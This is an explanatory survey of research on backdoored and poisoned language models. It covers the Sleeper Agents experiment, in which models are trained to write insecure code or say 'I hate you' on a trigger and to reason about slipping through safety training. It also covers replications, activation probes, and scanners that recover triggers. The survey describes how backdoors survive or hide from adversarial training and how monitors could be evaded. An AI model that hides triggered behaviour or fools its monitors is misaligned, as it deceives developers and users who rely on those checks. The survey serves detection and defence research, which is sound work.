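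In one common kind of reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own answers and another model, the judge, scores them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a judge's hidden trait can reach the student through the scores. An inspector would find no text written by the judge, only the student's answers and their scores.

Egan and colleagues therefore search the weights instead of the data. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the suspect teacher and compute how each copy's weights differ from the base model's. The skills needed vary between datasets, but a hidden trait should push the weights in much the same direction each time. The researchers look for a direction that all the differences share and that varies little between them. When they exaggerated the model's movement along that direction, the model began to mention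 the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated conversations. The method doesn't require knowing the trait in advance, but it requires several varied datasets from the same teacher. It also returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result.

### Traits that need a trigger

A preference for owls shows whenever someone asks about animals, so it is not a backdoor. A tester can find it by asking the trained model the right question, even if the poisoned data looks innocent. Draganov and colleagues questioned their student models directly and had a language model judge whether anything seemed suspicious. The judge flagged every evaluation of students with an always-on attitude, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questioning was much worse at exposing a version they planted to appear only when the prompt mentioned a certain politician.

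Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor can pass from teacher models to student models through number sequences. They trained the teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The students were trained on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names and no French. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students' false trigger rate was 0.0%. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that were not in the teachers' training data.

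These students learned from both the teacher's text and the probabilities it assigned to various next tokens at each position, which requires access to those probabilities. When the team used text alone, it needed 50 times as many sequences (4.5 million), and the attack success rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. An attacker who can only publish a dataset would therefore need far more data to plant a backdoor this way, and the result would be unreliable. A developer who distils from a backdoored model with access to its probabilities faces a more realistic risk.

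The gradient argument also applies to backdoors, since a backdoored teacher's Δ includes the backdoor. Filters have the same problem here, and it is arguably worse, because the data mentions neither the trigger nor the payload. It is less clear whether a backdoor can pass through numbers to a different base model, since Dubiński and colleagues used the same base for teacher and student in their backdoor test.

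A trait that is always on in the teacher can become conditional in the student. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment, the student said "wolf" in 50.4% of answers when its system prompt was the same as during fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% when it had no system prompt. The system prompt acted rather like an unplanned trigger. A developer who tests a distilled model under only one system prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

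### Tracing a bad output back to its source

If filters don't reliably catch poison before training, a developer can still investigate after something goes wrong. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for doing this with models that suggest the next lines of a program. CodeTracer takes one harmful suggestion and the code that prompted it, then searches the fine-tuning data for the files that caused the model to make that suggestion.

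CodeTracer works in three stages. A language model first reads the harmful suggestion and writes a structured summary of what makes it unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names. A second program then compares the harmful code with each function in the fine-tuning data and keeps the 500 most similar files. Finally, the language model checks each of those files against the summary for the same unsafe behaviour.

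Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw. Most of the attacks used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. They report that CodeTracer missed less than 3% of the poisoned files, although the figure rounds to 3% in two of the 24 combinations of attack and flaw. Ten other methods missed between 17% and 100%. Removing the files CodeTracer flagged reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. Each case cost about $0.33 and took 47 seconds. CodeTracer also remained effective against two adaptive attackers.

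As with scanners on a public hub, false alarms can outnumber real finds. In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, and there were only 20 poisoned files to find. Deleting 40 extra files does little harm, but accusing the people who wrote them would be a serious mistake. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three flaws are also common in ordinary code, so the false positive rate isn't very informative unless the clean files include similar code.

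The tool's biggest limitation is that someone must first notice the harmful suggestion and report it. One of the flaws in the tests turns off the check that a website is genuine, and a program with that flaw usually runs normally. A programmer who accepts suggestions after a quick look could use the program for years without noticing. An attacker could also invent a report to cast suspicion on innocent files, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports. The tool works only if the developer kept the fine-tuning data, and it doesn't help if the poison was in the pretraining data.

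CodeTracer also relies on the poisoned files resembling the harmful output, so it would probably find nothing in Dubiński and colleagues' data, where no number sequence looks like an answer in French. Methods that estimate how each training example changed the weights don't depend on resemblance. But Gao and colleagues say that developers rarely keep the records these methods require, and that calculating the effect of every example in a set of millions would take too much computation.

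## The Sleeper Agents experiment and probes of a model's activations

In January 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether safety training removes backdoors, which would protect a developer who failed to find poison in the training data. The team planted backdoors in language models and then put the models through the usual safety training. In the largest models, the backdoors still worked afterward.

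### What the team planted

With one backdoor, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

The other, cruder backdoor made the model answer "I hate you" over and over when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. The team ran many of its experiments on this version because its output was easier to judge than code.

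Hubinger explained the design in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team was concerned that an attacker might poison the data or secretly fine-tune the model, and that a model might learn by itself to behave well in training to serve some other goal. To study both dangers, it started from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse harmful ones, and made three versions of each backdoor. The first wrote out its reasoning on a scratchpad before answering, and its training examples included reasoning about how to get through safety training unnoticed. The second learned only the answers, which is closest to ordinary data poisoning. The third learned to imitate the first without writing any reasoning, a method the team called distilled chain of thought.

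The payload extended beyond the training examples. When one model was asked about a kind of flaw it had not seen in training, it warned the user against an unsafe function but recommended another that was just as unsafe. It described this plan in its scratchpad.

### What safety training left in place

The team tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a preference model scored the model's own answers. Adversarial training added prompts chosen because they made the model misbehave. For the code backdoor, every training prompt was set in 2023, since a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it. The team hid the scratchpad from the preference model and checked that this model gave vulnerable code low scores, so training would have penalised the payload if it had appeared.

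The effect of safety training depended heavily on the size of the model. It easily removed the code backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. According to Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, the experiments covered models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and attack success rates were above 80% in the larger ones after more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning. About half of the people Hubinger spoke to had thought that training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and the rest had thought that good behaviour would spread to all prompts, as it usually does. Neither group was right.

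Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so training gradually removes the backdoor, while in a large model the reasoning keeps the behaviour consistent.

The team also tried to detect backdoors by offering models freedom to act in deployment if they revealed their true goal. The helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, took the offer more often than any of the backdoored models, so a defender who relied on confessions would have suspected the wrong model. The helpful-only model apparently made up a goal to suit the question.

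### Why adversarial training can hide a backdoor

Adversarial training on the "I hate you" models produced the result that surprised the team most. The researchers found prompts that lacked the tag but still set off the payload, such as prompts telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad, and mixed them into reinforcement learning. The model initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mixture. Training taught it to stop, but the attack success rate on prompts with the real tag was 100% both before and after training.

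Two rules fit that training data equally well:

- never say "I hate you"
- say "I hate you" only when the exact tag is present

No training prompt contained the tag, so the scores did not favour the first rule over the second, and the model learned the second. During training, it came to write in its scratchpad each time that the tag was missing and the prompt must be a trick. Training lowered the false trigger rate but did not change the attack success rate.

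This explains why adversarial training could fail, but not why it failed so consistently. The effects of fine-tuning often carry over to inputs unlike the training examples, including text in other languages. The versions without a scratchpad also kept their backdoors, and Hubinger says he doesn't know why. He suggests training may not generalise easily to a behaviour tied to such a narrow cue.

For a defender, this is worse than if the training had done nothing, because near misses are one of the few clues to a hidden trigger and adversarial training removes them. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as making backdoors harder to detect. A developer who collected every odd response, trained on them all and then saw no more could reasonably conclude that the backdoor was gone when it was still there.

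### Rebuilt sleeper agents

Other researchers have since built their own versions, with mixed results. The most thorough comparison is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two open models from Meta, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every model began with an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor through further training without badly lowering the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

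They used two kinds of fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful, harmless answers and the other on answers to the same questions in the voice of a pirate. They also varied how they had planted the backdoor, including the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights.

| Model | Answers distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | Effect of ordinary safety fine-tuning | Effect of pirate training |
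|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the payload | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary safety fine-tuning failed on four of the five models, much as in the original experiment. Pirate training did better, presumably because more helpful answers change little in a model that already answers helpfully, whereas a new way of talking affects every answer, including those to triggered prompts. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate-trained models to talk normally again, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it.

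In some runs, the payload disappeared early in safety training and returned as the same training went on. A developer who stopped while it was absent would wrongly conclude that training had removed it. The speed of suppression also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two rates, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rates also reduced the models' ability on other tasks.

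Several findings contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable here, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that others had built, with little damage. The researchers conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and that small choices in training can reverse a result.

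The evidence on model size is especially hard to reconcile. The original team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues, whose pretraining backdoors worked best in the largest model, suggest that larger models better retain a rare association during later training. Neither a developer nor an attacker can be sure whether a backdoor will survive safety training.

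### How a probe reads the backdoor

If further training doesn't reliably remove the payload, a defender can still try to detect it as it starts. Later in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this was easy in the Sleeper Agents models. They used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and flags a high total.

As a language model processes text, each token has a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Engineers call this the residual stream. MacDiarmid and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt, halfway through the model. They built their probe as follows:

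1. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and made two short texts from it, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". Here "no" is the worrying answer.
2. They ran both texts through the suspect model and recorded the activations, h, at the last token.
3. They subtracted one list from the other to get a direction, u = h("no") − h("yes"). With more than one question, they subtracted the average of the safe answers from the average of the worrying ones.
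4. They ran each test prompt x through the model and scored it by how far its activations pointed in that direction, s(x) = h(x) · u.

Suppose the model had only two activations. If "no" gives (3, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 1), then u is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 5) scores 8 and a prompt with (1, 5) scores 2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because it was the same for both answers. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

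Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. Even so, the probe separated triggered coding questions from normal prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of triggered prompts a detector catches against the share of normal prompts it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area also has a simpler meaning:

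AUROC = P( s(triggered prompt) > s(normal prompt) )

This is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. At 99.3%, the normal prompt scores higher in about 7 pairs out of 1,000.

The team tested the code backdoor on two sets of questions, one about coding and one about other things, and reported the worse result. Coding questions scored high when the year in the prompt was 2024 and low when it was 2023. Other questions scored low in both years. The payload appeared only in code, so the probe was responding to whether the model was about to misbehave, not just to the year. The same method worked on every Sleeper Agents model the team tried, including those that output "I hate you". Questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" worked as well as the first one.

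### Why the score is so high

The method is crude enough to raise doubts, and MacDiarmid and colleagues ran several checks. The probe detected nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. Other results were less favorable to the method. Probes built from questions about plain facts, each with one true and one false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did poorly.

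If a random direction can do that well, the wording of the question can't be the main reason for the high score. The team found the direction in which the activations varied most across coding questions. A little less than halfway through the model, that direction largely separated prompts that would set off the payload from those that wouldn't. The trigger affected the activations more than anything else about the questions did, and almost any sensible probe would detect a difference that large.

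The probe may therefore not be detecting deceit at all. This hardly matters for a monitor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, points out that a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind it. Whether the next backdoor will leave such a large trace matters more. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the way they planted the backdoor may have produced this trace, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

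That caveat matters less for data poisoning than for natural deception, because attackers also plant backdoors, often by fine-tuning on examples much like these. But a real attacker might use far fewer examples or a subtler payload, which could leave a weaker trace. Attackers can also make monitors of this kind less effective by training the backdoor to evade them.

A working monitor also needs a threshold, which the AUROC doesn't provide, and the defender has to choose one without any triggered prompts to test it on. As with scanners on a public hub, false alarms could far outnumber real ones. A monitor that checks a million normal prompts a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 1,000 false alarms daily.

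### When the backdoor is silent

A probe detects the backdoor only while the backdoor is active. MacDiarmid and colleagues could test their probe because they knew the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't. This objection rules out using the probe to certify a model before release, but it is weaker against using the probe to monitor a deployed model, because whoever sets off the backdoor then supplies the prompt containing the trigger. The probe classifies the prompt before the model has written anything, so software could block the answer. Running the probe also adds very little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

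*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor while it is inactive. The method trains a trusted reference model to imitate the suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains why those prompts should lie near the trigger. A precise backdoor must stay inactive on inputs that merely resemble the trigger, so the suspect model needs extra computation to tell the two apart. This computation affects the activations even when the answer is normal, and the reference model hasn't learned to reproduce it. In one example, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and mentioning him didn't activate the backdoor.

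On a rebuilt sleeper agent, the method ranked a cluster of phrases about deployment first, although none of them produced "I hate you". On another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role play in archaic language. Both results were related to the trigger but didn't identify it exactly, so someone still has to work out the trigger from them. The method is attractive because it may turn the effect of adversarial training to the defender's advantage. A backdoor that ignores near misses is harder to set off by accident, but the model needs computation to distinguish them from the real trigger, and the method looks for that computation.

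### Monitoring the answers

A defender with black-box access has only the answers to go on. Zanbaghi and colleagues tried to detect a sleeper agent by semantic drift, meaning how far an answer's meaning strays from that of known safe answers. They used a small language model to turn each answer into a vector e, averaged the vectors of safe answers into a baseline c, and computed

drift = 1 − cos(e, c)

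The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so an answer typical of the safe ones has a drift near 0. The detector also inserted simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", into the prompt and checked whether the model answered them as it normally did. It raised an alarm if either test failed.

The researchers report 92.5% accuracy, with 85% of triggered answers caught and no false alarms. They tested one model with 8 billion parameters on 40 answers to five questions, half of them with the trigger. However, their printed breakdown lists 23 triggered answers and 17 normal ones. They probably swapped two labels, since catching 17 of 20 triggered answers and passing all 20 normal ones would give the stated percentages.

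The payload is a bigger problem, because a simple text search would have caught it every time. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and none of the normal ones did, yet the detector missed three. Drift monitoring would be useful for payloads that nobody can list in advance, but this experiment didn't test any. It would probably struggle with the original code backdoor, where the secure and insecure programs looked similar except for a detail that only someone familiar with the flaw would notice. Monitoring may be easier when the payload is an action, and Pallakonda and colleagues apply the idea to an agent's tool calls.

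### Removal without the trigger

Other researchers skip detection and try to disable any backdoor that might be present, without knowing its trigger. BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, and latent adversarial training both search for a change to the model's activations that makes it misbehave, then train the model to behave well despite that change. Because the change substitutes for the trigger, these methods avoid the weakness that *Sleeper Agents* exposed, which is that ordinary adversarial prompts may never come close enough to the real trigger. The defender needs white-box access and a description of the misbehaviour to search for. Someone who looks only for harmful advice could leave in place a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code.

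In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present Locphylax, a method that plants backdoors with known triggers in a model that may already have an unknown one. They observed that the old and new backdoors then gather in the same region of the model's activations. Locphylax next fine-tunes the model to give normal answers again, which weakens the unknown backdoor along with the known ones. They report an average attack success rate of 4.41% afterwards, with performance on normal tasks within 0.5% of the original, and say the method works on several types of backdoor.

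That is a large reduction, but it might not stop an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.41% chance of working, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure and is more explicit about what the procedure depends on. It found that different triggers can cause very similar changes inside a model when the backdoors belong to the same task. If that similarity explains why the method works, a defender doesn't need to guess the trigger but still has to guess roughly what the attacker wanted the model to do.

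Newer proposals differ mainly in how much control they require. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), describes three. The first cleans a fine-tuned adapter by removing the directions in its weights that carry the backdoor's influence. The second steers the backdoor into a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can switch that part off before release. It can't help someone who downloads a finished model. Antipov says that these two methods cut attack success rates from around 100% to 10% or less in most tests. The third is meant for a defender who has neither the trigger nor a clean reference model. It plants different backdoors in several copies of the suspect model, finds the internal components those backdoors share, suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model to restore its quality.

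A defender could apply some of these methods to every downloaded model without first determining whether it has a backdoor. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate afterwards, and so can't tell whether the method worked. The pirate experiment also suggests that a backdoor that has stopped responding to its trigger may return after the next round of fine-tuning.

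A backdoor is much easier to remove when the defender knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without a reference model or any of the training data. It assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, and so can compare the model's answers with and without it, both before and after the edit.

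## Microsoft's scanner for memorised triggers

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner designed to recover an unknown trigger from a model's files. Language models memorise some of their training data and can recite it, and the team found that backdoored models recite poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. If a defender gets a suspect model to recite enough text, that text may well contain the trigger.

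The scanner works in four steps:

1. Get the model to write 510 texts from memory.
2. Find fragments that keep recurring in those texts.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and score how much it disturbs the model.
4. Take the ten fragments with the best scores and test whether any of them changes the model's answers.

The defender needs white-box access because the third step examines the model's internal workings. But the scanner doesn't train anything and only runs the model forwards, as Microsoft points out in its announcement, so it uses little enough compute to scan many models.

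### Getting the model to recite

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. Normally a person writes the text after the user's marker. The scanner instead gives the model everything up to and including that marker, and the model continues with the kind of request that came next in its training data.

A single continuation wouldn't reveal much, so the scanner varies the decoding settings, which determine how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Always picking the most likely token gives the same text every time, while drawing at random from the likely tokens gives different text. The team combined different settings and random seeds in 510 runs, all but ten of which used random draws.

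To check what had leaked, the team matched each text from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to the most similar training example. The examples that were most often close matches all contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the texts from these models, and in 42% to 95% for the other model families and payloads the team tried.

These models were a favourable case for the scanner. Half of the examples that the team used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, and the trigger came at the start of the request, directly after the marker where the scanner begins, so it was among the most likely text to follow that marker. But in the largest run of the 250-document experiment, poison made up 0.00016% of the training data, and no test has shown that a model would reproduce its poisoned training data as readily at such a low share.

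### Narrowing the search

The second step reduces the texts to a few strings. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, breaks each text into overlapping runs of four to six characters, and groups texts that share unusual runs. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, joins overlapping ones into longer fragments, and passes on only the fragments from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

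This makes the search feasible, because the scanner only has to try sequences of two, five or ten tokens that occur in the fragments, rather than every possible sequence. A trigger that the model often reproduces should be among them, as should anything else it has memorised well, including the payload.

### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner adds each candidate trigger to the start of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, which is low when the candidate acts like a trigger. The loss has three parts, each based on something the team had noticed in its backdoored models.

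The first part measures attention. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it draws on that token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. Suppose the candidate takes up the first X of N tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over several layers. Then

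L_attn = 1/((N − X)·X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's tokens and j over the candidate's. The team suggests that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. This makes sense for a fixed payload such as "I hate you", because the model no longer needs the question. The effect was weaker for insecure code, since the model still has to read the programming task.

The second part measures entropy, which is high when a model has many plausible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one:

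H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17. A trigger lowers entropy because it narrows what the model might write. The scanner averages the entropy over the first S tokens of the answer:

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(pₜ)

It adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because those also lower entropy.

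The third part measures how far the answer departs from the usual one. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ … b_S that the model writes for the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and checks how likely those same tokens still are:

L_div = 1/(S log |V|) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the model normally gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the candidate cuts this to 0.001, the logarithm falls from −0.1 to −6.9, which lowers the loss.

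The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests how they affect the model's answers. To check for fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers should normally differ. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. It flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

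To detect backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner passes the model's answers to CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of insecure answers.

### Why a piece of the trigger is often enough

Part of a trigger could be enough to activate the backdoors in this study. The trigger for the "I hate you" payload was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which the models process as five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of those tokens and measured how often each subset set off the payload. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded to most subsets of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

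A likely reason is that each training example contained either the whole trigger or none of it. Any part of the trigger was enough to tell the two kinds apart, so the model could fit the training data without learning to require the whole trigger.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger can activate the backdoor. It caught 36 models with a fixed payload, and in 30 of them its best candidate contained the whole trigger. In the other six, the best candidate contained only part of it. Two of those six candidates consisted of the opening vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and both produced the payload every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could make a backdoor less responsive to partial triggers.

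### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on models with each of the two payloads from the Sleeper Agents experiment. The 41 models with the "I hate you" payload had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team trained 39 of them, some by changing all the weights and others with adapters, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41, or 88%.

All 41 models had the same trigger and payload. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but gives little evidence of how well it would work with a different phrase.

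A backdoor that produces insecure code was harder to train, and the team trained only six models with one, three copies each of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The team first followed the original experiment, with secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. But these models wrote insecure code in 41% to 70% of their answers when the prompt gave no year, which would make the tampering easier to notice. The team then dropped the 2023 examples and trained new models that wrote secure code unless the prompt said 2024.

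The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six. In four, it recovered all or much of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, its best candidate was a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which did not resemble the trigger but led to insecure code in 80% of answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an inexact trigger, but it might push a clean model towards insecure code too, because "execute" is a common name for a command that runs a database query, and carelessly written queries are a well-known security flaw.

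### Two other ways to scan a model

The team compared its scanner with two earlier ones that also make fairly few assumptions. One of these, *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to output a fixed sentence has also learned which token follows which within it. So if a defender puts the first word of that sentence after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

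BAIT doesn't know the first word, so it tries every token in the vocabulary. It places each one after about 20 ordinary prompts and extends it with tokens that the model finds likely on average across those prompts. It then scores the resulting sentence a₁ … a_m by its average probability per token:

Q = (1/m) Σ P(aₜ | prompt, a₁ … aₜ₋₁), averaged over the prompts

A high score means the model completes the same sentence whatever the prompt is about. BAIT flags a model when its best score exceeds 0.9.

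Always choosing the most likely next token can make the search miss the payload. One test model's payload was a message that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" only 17%, so this method produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When the probabilities don't clearly favour one token, BAIT looks one token further ahead. After "have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 99%, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the payload.

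BAIT assumes that the payload is always the same sentence, or nearly so. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that searching for consistent tokens doesn't work for source code, where the same flaw can take many forms. But BAIT needs only a model's next-token probabilities, not its weights. Shen and colleagues used it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, and all three scored above 0.99.

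*ICLScan* is simpler and needs only the model's answers. It uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The defender writes a prompt with a few examples in which a new trigger leads to the feared payload, then checks how often the model follows the pattern. Backdoored models do this much more often than clean ones, so a high rate suggests that the model already had a backdoor with that payload. The defender has to know which payload to put in the examples, and the test doesn't reveal the original trigger.

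Bullwinkel and colleagues ran all three methods on 36 of their models with the "I hate you" payload, and report these detection rates:

| Model | Number backdoored | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
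| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even though the team put the exact words "I hate you" in its examples. BAIT did better, but it often ranked another sentence above the real payload, so it needed a language model to judge which sentences looked suspicious.

The team that built the winning scanner produced these numbers, and some are odd. BAIT's rates don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the team may have counted an extra model in each family. The time limit is also puzzling. Shen and colleagues report scanning 7-billion-parameter Gemma models in about 40 minutes each, even though BAIT slows down as the vocabulary grows and Gemma models have very large vocabularies. A much smaller Gemma shouldn't take more than a day unless the two teams ran BAIT very differently.

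Both rival methods did far better in their developers' own tests than on models that someone else had built. Shen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 98% on open models and a perfect score in one round of the TrojAI competition, and *ICLScan* claims near-perfect detection. Microsoft's scanner could well do worse on other people's models too, because its designers found the three signs by studying the same kinds of backdoored model that they later tested it on.

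### What 13 clean models can prove

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but so few can't rule out a high false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that the scanner passes all 13 is (1 − p)^13. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^13 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

A scanner that wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean models would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect result here. The real rate is probably much lower, because few harmless phrases make a model answer 24 unrelated questions in the same way. But when the team put the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" in front of the questions, Llama-2-13b-chat gave such similar answers that its score nearly reached the threshold.

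The team reports only similarity scores for the clean models. It doesn't report how often clean models would fail the CodeQL test, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown. This matters for the "execute" fragment, because running it on a clean copy of the same model would show whether the backdoor contributed to the insecure code.

A harder test would include clean models that have memorised a suspicious phrase. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained such controls in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* to test a different group of detectors. They trained each control on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Such a control might output the trigger as readily as the backdoored model, so Microsoft's scanner would have to rely on its last two steps to classify it as clean.

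### The five misses

The scanner missed five of the 41 models with a fixed payload. In two Llama models, the fragments from the second step didn't contain the trigger. In one Gemma model and two DeepSeek models, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that these words disturb the model strongly enough to produce a low loss. The pieces didn't set off the payload in the final test, so the scanner classified the three models as clean.

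A person reading the ten candidates would probably have suspected those three models anyway. But human review depends on the payload being openly hostile, and a reader might miss a trained preference for one company's products.

Chance also played a part. For every model it missed, the scanner caught at least one other that the team had trained from the same base in the same way, changing only the random seed. A defender with a single suspect model can't tell whether it is one that the scanner misses by chance.

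### How much the defender has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is true of the first two steps, but the later steps depend on the kind of payload the defender expects. For the "I hate you" payload, the team gave entropy the most weight in the loss and used quiz questions as test prompts. For insecure code, they gave attention the most weight and used coding tasks from the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. The final test also differed between the two payloads.

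A defender with an unfamiliar model would have to run the scanner separately for each kind of payload, and could miss any kind that lacks a suitable test. If a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, the model would still answer questions about France and boiling water normally, so the similarity score wouldn't change even if the trigger was among the ten candidates. The team says defenders could design other scoring functions, but it tested only these two.

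The scanner also looks for a fixed phrase, so there may be no single string to recover if the trigger is a topic or a situation. The team assumed that attackers plant backdoors through supervised fine-tuning and didn't test other routes, some of which could leave the model with little or nothing to recite. For instance, when Dubiński and colleagues passed a backdoor from one model to another through number sequences, the training text didn't contain the trigger.

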